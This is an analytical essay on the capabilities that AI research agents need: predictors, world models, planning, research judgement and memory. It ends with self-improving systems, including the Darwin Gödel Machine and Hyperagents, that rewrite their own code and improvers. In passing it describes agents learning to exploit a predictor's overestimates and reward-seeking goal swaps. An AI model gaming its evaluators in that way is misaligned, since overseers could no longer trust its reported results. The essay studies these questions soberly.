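The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though for randomised agents the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Richens and colleagues also found that, in a simulated world with 20 states, the method recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that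 violated the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, since Richens and colleagues proved that they can be optimal without their choices revealing anything about these probabilities. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or that adding a separate predictor would make a weak agent stronger. It does imply that planning skill can't replace a world model, because the model's accuracy limits how well an agent can do across long-term goals.

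### Ideas unlike anything in the records

A predictor learns from past results, but the most valuable ideas may be the ones least like anything tried before. Suppose 19 of the 20 good ideas in the filter example are worth 1% each and the last, an unusual one, is worth 20%. If the loose filter passes each ordinary good idea 80% of the time but the unusual one only 20% of the time, it keeps an average of 77% of the good ideas but only about half of the total gain. The agent still gains more than twice as much per run as it would without a filter, but the filter rejects the most valuable idea 80% of the time.

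Wang and colleagues give an example of how records of past experiments can mislead. In most of their training setups, variants of the optimiser Muon had reduced the error. A simple predictor that looks up the most similar past experiments therefore forecast that another variant would reduce nanochat's error by 0.018 bits per byte. But nanochat already used Muon, and the change increased the error by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted an increase of 0.035. General knowledge of how a method works can evidently correct predictions based on superficial similarity.

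However, none of these studies tested whether a predictor could recognise a breakthrough in advance. Muon was already well known, so that case is weak evidence about how a predictor would handle ideas that nobody understands yet. Ko and colleagues tested new programs on the same 17 tasks that supplied their training data, and Bansal and colleagues used old public competitions.

Updating the predictor only partly solves the problem. New results come from the candidates the predictor selected, so an idea it wrongly rejected tends to stay rejected, much like a false warning in an agent's notes. One of Ko and colleagues' search methods gives uncertain candidates a bonus so that some of them are actually run, and JANUS rewards experiments that would provide new information. Neither method helps much when the predictor is confidently wrong.

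### Exploiting the predictor's errors

Choosing the candidate with the highest prediction also favours candidates that the predictor overrates. Suppose that no candidate would produce any gain and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The highest predicted gain will average about 1.0 point among 4 candidates, 1.8 among 16, and 3.2 among 1,000. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates, so it is a drawback of the strict filter's long list of ideas that the earlier arithmetic left out.

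The problem can get worse when the agent learns, because it may learn to propose whatever its predictor overrates. Cui and colleagues check the agent and world model together because an updated agent may propose candidates on which even an improved predictor is unreliable. Their code-repair experiment kept the agent fixed, so it did not test this joint check.

Running real experiments limits the harm from prediction errors. Ko and colleagues' agent always runs a program when its predicted score is the best so far, so an overrated program wastes only one run and cannot become the final answer based on a prediction alone. The risk is greater when an agent learns from predicted results without checking them, which RSI-Anything allows under certain conditions. The predictor's errors can then become part of the agent and influence what it proposes next.

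## What do planning and research judgement add?

A world model predicts what a single change will do. Planning uses such predictions to choose a sequence of changes, some of which help only later. An agent plans within a search when it decides which earlier version to build on and what to try next. Planning a project that lasts for days also requires it to divide up the work, notice that an approach has failed and decide when a result is good enough. Research judgement affects all of these choices, as well as the choice of what problem to work on, which comes before any plan.

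### Greedy, tree and evolutionary search

Suppose an agent can make three edits to a training script that takes 100 seconds to run. A faster GPU routine saves 10 seconds. A new data layout, on its own, adds 5 seconds. A new data reader saves 35 seconds but crashes without the new layout. The fastest version of the script has all three edits and takes 60 seconds.

Greedy search always builds on the best version so far. The agent tries the faster routine, which brings the script's run time to 90 seconds, and keeps it. Adding the layout raises the time to 95 seconds, so the agent discards it. When the agent tries the reader, the script crashes. No single edit improves on 90 seconds, so the agent is stuck.

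Tree search keeps the other versions too and can return to one that isn't the best. Here the agent can go back to the 105-second script with the new layout, add the reader to reach 70 seconds, and then add the faster routine to reach 60. The hard part is knowing when to go back. Monte Carlo tree search, a common method, gives each branch the score

$$\bar{x} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average result in that branch, $n$ is the number of runs spent on it, $N$ is the number of runs so far, and $c$ sets how strongly the agent favours neglected branches. Suppose six runs with the faster routine have saved 7 seconds on average, and the only run in the layout branch lost 5. With $c = 15$, the two branches score 15.5 and 15.9, so the agent now returns to the layout.

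Evolutionary search maintains a population of versions, changing some and combining others. If the population keeps the slow script with the new layout, a later version can add the reader and run in 70 seconds. Combining that version with the 90-second script gives 60 seconds in one step, without having to search for the faster routine again.

Tree and evolutionary search use some runs on poor versions, which helps only if some of those versions lead to better ones. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found that a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent, with the other four well behind. Greedy search tended to do better where there were many possible improvements, and tree and evolutionary search where there were few. The researchers then built an agent that explores more broadly once progress stalls, and it beat all six. Because they designed it after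 seeing the earlier results, they describe its performance as initial support for the explanation.

A greedy agent can also escape the trap at 90 seconds by proposing the layout and the reader as one edit. A language model can do this if it understands why the reader needs the layout. Much of the planning then happens while the model writes its proposal, before the search strategy has any proposals to choose between.

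### Do better strategies or better proposals matter more?

In 2025, researchers at Meta tested the two separately on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the machine-learning site Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its solution would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The researchers divided each agent into a search strategy, which picks an earlier solution to work on, and a set of operators, procedures that turn it into a new one. An operator can fix a bug, for example, or improve a solution that already works.

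The operators limited performance more than the search strategy did. *ScienceFlow* (2026) recounts that replacing the search strategy of an existing agent called AIDE with Monte Carlo tree search or evolutionary search brought only marginal benefits when its operators stayed the same. The best combination of new operators and search strategy raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on a subset of 22 competitions, or by about two medals. That comparison changed both parts, so the evidence that operators matter more comes from the runs that kept AIDE's operators.

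This makes sense because a strategy can only choose among the candidates that the operators produce. If the model never generates a candidate involving the data reader, no strategy will get the script down to 60 seconds.

The study also found a gap between the validation scores that guided the search and the scores on the final test. A more thorough search can widen this gap because it has more chances to find a solution that does well on the validation data by luck. An agent therefore needs to judge which scores to trust, and a better tree search method doesn't give it that ability.

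### Anthropic's tests of execution and judgement

Anthropic's speed exercise measures proposals and search together. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in Anthropic's measurements from before it corrected the test. The exercise involves planning, because the model has to order its edits and respond to each timing. But feedback comes quickly, and people set the goal in advance, so the exercise doesn't test judgement about whether a faster script is worth having.

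Agents can also design experiments when the goal is clear. In April 2026, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

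A third test concerned individual research decisions. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

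Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had taken a strong step, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If detours made up a tenth of all decisions and the 20% rate applied to the rest, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model like Mythos Preview about 24% of the time overall. Detours would have to make up more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions for that figure to reach 50%. These estimates are rough because most real decisions are probably neither clear detours nor clearly strong.

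The judge also knew how the researcher's step had worked out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any hidden problem with the suggestion was less likely to count against it.

The comparison between the two models is fairer because both were tested on the same moments. If the two results are treated as independent, the 13-point rise is about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that the newer model chooses next steps better. Anthropic argues that this matters because everyday research is largely a chain of such decisions. However, a model could choose each step sensibly and still pursue a project that was not worth doing.

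### Carrying a project through

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

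where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it may need much less time itself.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days for a person, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

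Such long tasks usually have many steps, and an agent has to recover from its mistakes. If each of 100 steps carries a 1% risk of an error that ruins the result, the agent will finish correctly only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of five of those errors, it will finish correctly 82% of the time. Planning helps because an agent can schedule checks and keep a working version to fall back on. But the horizon would also rise if the model made fewer mistakes or kept better notes, so a longer horizon isn't a direct measure of better planning. Some tasks also take people days because they involve a lot of reading and coding, with few difficult decisions.

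Exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, not all doublings are equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

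Real research tasks give a much shorter horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups and fit METR's curve, the horizon is about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. On this rough calculation, the horizon doubled about every five months. That is still fast, but 27 hours is about twelve times the October figure.

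Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so overstate what AI systems can do in practice. That probably explains part of the gap. Missing context may explain another part, because an employee knows things about a project that nobody has written down for the agent. If so, better memory would help more than better planning.

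Success at OpenAI also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

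### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index misses something that matters in this work.

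In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Relying on a first attempt is even more limited than greedy search, which keeps trying new edits. The best of four attempts is typically about one standard deviation better than the average, so an agent that stops at its first can end up with a worse result. But extra attempts help only if the agent can tell which is best, and the models in Epoch's test also preferred their own output to better human work.

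Web search can partly remedy the reuse of ideas. *ScienceFlow* describes an agent called MLE-STAR that searches the web before it starts, which counteracts the tendency to choose familiar, outdated models. The agent can then draw on newer ideas, though they still come from other people.

METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design, where newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

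### Is judgement a separate capability?

Much of research judgement looks like a combination of memory, prediction and planning. Suppose an agent must choose between two experiments. One has a 40% chance of a 1% speedup and leads nowhere else. The other has only a 10% chance of a 1% speedup, but if it works it opens up ten cheap follow-ups, each with a 50% chance of another 1%. An agent that looks one step ahead will choose the first, with an expected gain of 0.4% against 0.1%. An agent that counts the follow-ups will choose the second, with an expected gain of

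$$10\% \times (1\% + 10 \times 50\% \times 1\%) = 0.6\%$$

The second agent has only planned further ahead, though this may look like better taste. Its probabilities come from a world model, which depends partly on records of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues found that such records greatly improve predictions, which supports this view.

That calculation treats a 1% speedup as worth having. Somebody has to decide whether it is, and whether to work on speed at all. A new evaluation, for example, is useful only if it measures something that people need to know and can't already find out. The agent can't determine whether it does by predicting a model's score on it.

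Choosing a problem is probably also a matter of prediction, because a good problem is one whose solution will help a lot of later work. But this kind of prediction is unusually hard to learn, because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and nobody sees what the alternatives would have led to. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. A model could therefore become excellent at predicting the results of five-minute training runs while hardly improving at choosing problems.

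Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. The results on evaluation design are some evidence for this. A better test would be to give several models the same records, forecasts and planning procedure and compare the problems they chose. If their choices still differed greatly, judgement would have to include something besides the other three capabilities.

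### How much judgement does incremental progress need?

Planning and research judgement may add little, according to Anthropic. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, so people could keep that part and leave the rest to AI systems. The current arrangement is similar. According to an excerpt in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work.

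An example with invented figures shows why small steps could be enough. Suppose small steps make training 2.5 times more efficient every year, and a major new idea adds another factor of ten every five years. After five years, the small steps alone give a 98-fold improvement, and the new idea raises this to about 980-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the small steps account for two thirds of the progress.

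This assumes that small steps would continue at the same rate without big ideas, which is doubtful. Many small improvements depend on a larger change, just as the data reader in the earlier example is useless until someone adopts the new layout. Researchers have spent years refining the Transformer, which they could not have done before it was invented.

Choosing the right ideas may also become more important as ideas get easier to carry out. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

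Judgement matters even for very small improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that human contributors needed about 16 hours to make the NanoGPT speedrun 1% faster. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR also had six models try to improve an already highly optimised record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing power and operating costs. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many were not very original.

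Newer models would probably do better, but they too would have to decide which ideas to test. If three quarters of those 16 hours went into failed ideas, someone who could always recognise such ideas in advance would need only 4 hours for each 1% speedup.

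## Can strength in one capability make up for weakness in another?

An agent that recognises bad ideas before testing them needs fewer trials, so good judgement can partly make up for slow experiments. How much one capability can substitute for another depends on how they combine. Two simple cases lead to opposite conclusions about which one to improve first.

Suppose a developer estimates how many findings a month an agent could make if each capability were the only limit: 40 for memory, 30 for sample efficiency, 20 for world modelling and 10 for planning. If the weakest capability determines the agent's output, it makes 10 findings a month. Suppose a second agent also starts at 10, but its capabilities multiply, as in the four-factor product used earlier. For either agent, a month of development can raise either memory by 50% or planning by 20%.

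| What the developer improves | Findings if capabilities multiply | Findings if the weakest sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Memory, by 50% | 15 | 10 |
| Planning, by 20% | 12 | 12 |

If the capabilities multiply together, the developer should work on whichever is easiest to improve. Here that is memory, even though it is already the agent's strongest capability. Doubling memory would also make up for halving planning. If the weakest capability limits the agent, improving memory doesn't help, and the developer should work on planning first. After four months of that work, planning would no longer be the limit, because it would allow 20.7 findings while world modelling would allow only 20.

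Real research probably lies somewhere in between, partly because the time spent on its stages adds up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which setting the direction takes 5. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, the project would be only 20 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered it when Claude began writing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

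A weakness that slows every step by the same proportion does less damage. Forethought points out that progress can still accelerate if every step takes 50% longer. Steps of 12, 8 and 5.3 months would become 18, 12 and 8 months, so each would still be shorter than the one before.

### Can a better planner replace a world model?

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested this on 24 tasks that required an agent to call tools from two or three separate services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The baseline agent made a call, read the result and decided what to do next. The other agents planned the whole sequence of calls before making any, using a language model to simulate each tool's response. The study combined two planning methods with three simulators, and ran every setup with a weaker and a stronger model as the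 planner.

| | Weaker planner (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stronger planner (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task, no added world model | 7.04 | 29.78 |
| Tool calls per task, with a world model | 1.46 to 2.83 | 1.12 to 7.91 |
| Overall score, no added world model | 36.1 | 56.6 |
| Overall score, with a world model | 30.1 to 44.8 | 36.0 to 52.1 |

The weaker planner scored higher with a world model in five of the six combinations, but the stronger planner did best without a world model and beat every agent that had one. It worked largely by trial and error, making about 30 calls per task, often several at once. About one in six calls failed.

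Ganapavarapu and Patel emphasise the savings in calls, and conclude that an explicit world model matters more as planners get stronger. But some of those savings came from agents doing too little. One agent averaged 1.12 calls per task, which in most cases was too few to reach two services, and it scored lowest of the agents with the stronger planner. Simulation also takes time, so three of the six combinations with that planner were slower than the baseline.

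The scores may also understate how much world models help. Agents with a world model carried out their plans without revising them after seeing real results, because the researchers left out revision to save money. The samples are also small, and the token counts for the combination that scored 52.1 cover only 8 tasks.

Trial and error is a good substitute for prediction when trials are quick, as most of these tool calls were, but not when each trial is a 38-hour training run like those in Hugging Face's search for a data mixture. Thirty such runs in sequence would take about 47 days, and seven would take about 11.

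Sonnet also made its own predictions about what each tool would do, so the test compared an internal world model with an added one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, looked more closely at what an added world model contributes. Their system, WorldEvolver, plays two text games, one about household chores and one about school science. The agent drafts an action and a world model predicts the result. If confidence in the prediction is high enough, the agent receives it before making its final choice. The world model records the results of past actions, along with rules it derives from its mistaken predictions.

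These predictions raised the success rate of Gemma 4 26B, the weaker model, in all four combinations of game and agent type, by 4.8 points on average. With GPT-5.4-mini, success rose in two combinations and fell in two, and the average change was close to zero. The confidence intervals with and without the world model overlapped in all four combinations. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger model gained less because it could already work out what most actions would do. Yet it still failed about half of the household tasks after five attempts at each, so it had plenty of room to improve, but better predictions of the next step didn't improve its results.

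A poor world model can be worse than none, because an agent that acts on bad predictions loses some of the skill it already had. Two earlier methods lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, in one case from 50.0% to 30.6%. Neither simple case allows for this, since in both, gaining some of a capability never hurts.

Zhang and colleagues also compared memory that lasted from task to task with memory that they kept erasing, and found that erasing it hurt the agents' predictions much more than their success. The share of exactly correct predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7% on the science game and from 52.9% to 43.9% on the household game, while success rates fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. A wrong prediction does no harm unless it leads to an action that the agent can't correct afterwards. In the test of success rates, the agents also kept their memory across all five attempts at a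 task, so they lost only what they had learned from other tasks.

### Memory and feedback without a change of strategy

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to AI research itself. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The paper distinguishes execution, such as fixing bugs and tuning settings, from strategy, the choice of training method, data source and stages. In 1,338 attempts by three agent systems, only 2.1% of the steps from one training run to the next changed the strategy. The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly retrained all of a model's weights, while Codex mostly used methods that train only a small number of them.

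Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of written skills, and a separate agent that diagnosed its results. The task was to post-train a small model in ten hours. With this help, Opus closed 75.1% of the gap between the raw model and its developer's finished version, compared with 48.6% without it.

Removing the journal lowered the score by 9.6 points, removing the skills by 8.5 and removing the evaluator by 18.3. These losses total 36.4 points, more than the 26.5 that the three components together had added, so each seems to help more when the others are present. Removing any one component still left part of the gain, so the system wasn't strictly limited by its weakest component. This is weak evidence about how the components combine, because each benchmark had only three runs and results varied widely between runs.

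The help hardly affected the agent's strategy. The agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On one coding test, the journal recorded that the current method had stopped producing gains, and the evaluator kept recommending reinforcement learning. The agent wrote a script for reinforcement learning but never ran it. More reasoning didn't help much either. On competition mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens produced one more correct answer, which could be chance.

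A single instruction from a person had more effect. On each of three benchmarks, the researchers went back to the middle of a finished run and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative strategy. The final score was higher each time, by up to 17.44 points. When they told it only to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

Deciding to abandon an approach is the closest thing to a weakest link in the experiments so far, since memory, feedback and extra computing power all improved the work but did not lead the AI to make that decision. But the researchers chose when to change course and what to try instead after the original run had ended, so hindsight may have helped them. They also left out newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, because their results varied too much or they had trained on the test questions. Newer models may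 be better at changing course.

### Which capability do researchers think is missing?

Anthropic described much the same gap in 2026, writing that people still have the advantage in research judgement, including knowing when an approach is a dead end. Its evidence comes from its own records, including the test in which models proposed the next step in real research sessions. Those records also suggest that the gap is closing. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude judged the results. Anthropic allows that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

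张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* summarises related views from two of the three guests in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects poor judgement to keep holding models back in research and engineering. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says that a self-driving loop must set goals, pursue them, judge the results and set new goals, while staying on track for a long time. Both views are opinions based on experience, not measurements.

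In the 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead calls continual learning the main bottleneck. The evidence came largely from Patel's own experience of spending over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for the Dwarkesh Podcast. A model could learn Patel's writing preferences during a session, but had lost them by the next. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi replies that putting a set of well-chosen examples in the context might solve that problem, so that learning within a session would make up for the lack of continual learning. Charlie O'Neill, the third participant in the debate, points to catastrophic forgetting, which sets in after hundreds of small updates to a model's weights.

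Patel's view of what this implies for AI research has changed. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* called it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would discover how to give AI those abilities. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, in large part because of progress in fields where a computer can check the answers. Patel still maintains, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that the missing learning abilities make models less productive. Both claims can be true if strength at checkable work makes up for weak continual learning in AI research, but not in most other jobs.

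Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks the capability AI lacks is a world model. He says that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their own actions (Brown University, 2026). His evidence is mostly about the physical world. He said in Seoul that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He also says that by the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. The total is roughly 100 terabytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*).

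This argument is stronger for robots than for AI research. LeCun grants that language models do well at programming and mathematics, and a system doing AI research mostly has to predict how code and training runs will behave. In the test by Bansal and colleagues, the best model was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Besides world models, LeCun also asks for consistent memory, planning and reasoning, according to a transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

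Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubts that any special capability is missing. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he stands by a hypothesis from 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute". thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists the factors that matter under this hypothesis as computing power, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and some technical conditions for stable training. Amodei thinks learning within a context falls between human short-term and long-term learning, and that the remaining difference from people probably doesn't matter. The evidence is that progress since 2017 has roughly followed the expected path. However, a smooth overall trend could include a weakness that has not yet begun to limit progress, and it doesn't show whether scale removes weaknesses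 or engineers remove them one at a time.

### What ablations can settle

An ablation can show that a component helps a particular agent on a particular task, but not which capability to improve first, even for that agent. In the invented agent whose weakest capability limits its output, completely removing any of the four capabilities would stop the agent, so all four would appear equally important. Halving memory, sample efficiency or world modelling wouldn't reduce its output, because each would still allow at least 10 findings a month. Halving planning would cut its output in half. The developer needs to know the effect of a small improvement, which ablations rarely measure.

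A ranking from one task may not hold for another. Planners that try things out do better when tool calls are quick, while prediction is more useful when each trial is a long training run. Combining such results into a ranking for AI research as a whole would require knowing how much of the research resembles each task, which none of these studies measured. The studies also set the goal in advance, so the ability to choose a good problem counts for little in their results.

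Experiments that vary several capabilities together are more useful. In *MCP-Cosmos*, which varied two, the best world model raised the weaker planner's score by 8.7 points but lowered the stronger planner's by 4.5. Testing all four capabilities at two levels each would require 16 versions of an agent. Running one search as large as Hugging Face's for each version would take about 176,000 chip-hours, and repeat runs to check whether the results were due to chance would add to that.

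## Have search agents built better search agents?

People designed most of the agents in these experiments and chose what to change about them. Some researchers have instead let agents rewrite the code of agents like themselves. This setup can directly test whether an improved agent is also better at making improvements.

### The equal-budget test

A self-improving agent does tasks, such as speeding up a training script, and it also rewrites agents. Gains compound only if it gets better at rewriting agents, and a higher score on the tasks doesn't show that it has.

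A fair test gives the old and new versions the same rewriting job. Both use the same language model, start from the same agent and have the same budget. The researchers then score the resulting agents on tasks that played no part in the rewriting. If $G(I, A, B)$ is the gain that improver $I$ produces in agent $A$ with budget $B$, a new improver $I_1$ is better than its predecessor $I_0$ when

$$G(I_1, A, B) > G(I_0, A, B)$$

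For gains to keep compounding, the next improver, $I_2$, must also beat $I_1$, and so on for several rounds.

The starting agent has to be the same because the easy improvements come first. An improver that adds 10 points to a crude agent and then 5 to a refined one may have become better at improving agents, since the refined one is harder to improve. The budget also has to be the same because more attempts usually produce a better result. In *RSI-Opt* (2026), later versions of an agent inherit tools and procedures from earlier ones, but showing that the inheritance helps would require a comparison with independent proposals on the same budget.

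### From proofs to experiments

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would need no such test. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite would serve its current goals. *Goedel Machines* explains that this requirement also stops the machine from swapping its goals for bogus ones that promise large rewards. However, the machine ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove. That rules out nearly everything a search agent does in practice, since nobody can prove that a new learning rate will lower a model's error without training the model.

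Later systems replaced proofs with experiments. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) used a language model to improve other programs, and its developers also ran it on its own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent that edits its own code instead of having a separate agent do it. Its developers hoped that as the agent got better at coding, it would make better edits to itself, and the gains would compound.

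### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of past versions. It starts with a single coding agent and repeats five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have produced few working offspring so far.
2. A fixed procedure, written by people, examines the parent's code and test results and writes an instruction about what to improve.
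3. The parent follows the instruction and edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 more.
5. If the new agent works, the system adds it to the archive with its score.

The archive serves the same purpose as the population in evolutionary search.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a set of 50 training tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, which is mostly tasks the system had not used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the harness.

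The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself. This is plausible, because editing an agent is a coding task, but an agent can do well on other coding tasks and still be bad at this one. Zhou and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that chooses which branches to pursue based on how well an agent's descendants perform. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't improve step 2, which follows a fixed, human-written procedure.

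Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed that restriction by making the code that proposes improvements part of the program that the agent can edit. They tested the system on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. They also tested one version with the improver frozen and another with no archive, so that each new agent replaced the last. The table gives median scores on unseen tasks after 100 rounds, from five runs of each version.

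| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver and archive | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Original, with step 2 rewritten by people for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zero scores for paper decisions make the contrast look larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and most runs of the weaker versions probably never fixed that. The robot scores are more informative, and on these the full version also did significantly better than the versions without an archive or with a frozen improver. It did not do significantly better than the version whose instructions people had adapted by hand. Letting the system edit its own improver saved human work, but there is no clear evidence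 that it produced a better improver than people could write.

### Testing the improver separately

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test close to the equal-budget one. They took improvers that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and had them build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver had 50 rounds and could not change during the test.

The median gain was zero with the original improver and 0.630 with the evolved improvers. Pairing an evolved improver with the original task agent gave a gain of 0.620, while pairing the original improver with an evolved task agent gave only 0.100. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from better improvers.

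The evolved improvers had written code to track performance and keep a persistent memory. In one note, they recorded that the version with the most accurate paper decisions was too harsh, that a later version was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Nobody had told the system to build a long-term memory, so this is some evidence that memory is useful for self-improvement in general.

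However, the original improver was easy to beat, since this starting agent also scored zero because of its answer format. The advantage nearly vanished in a longer test where the improvers could keep rewriting themselves. After 200 rounds, runs that began with an evolved improver reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The evolved improvers started ahead, but there is no sign that they kept improving faster.

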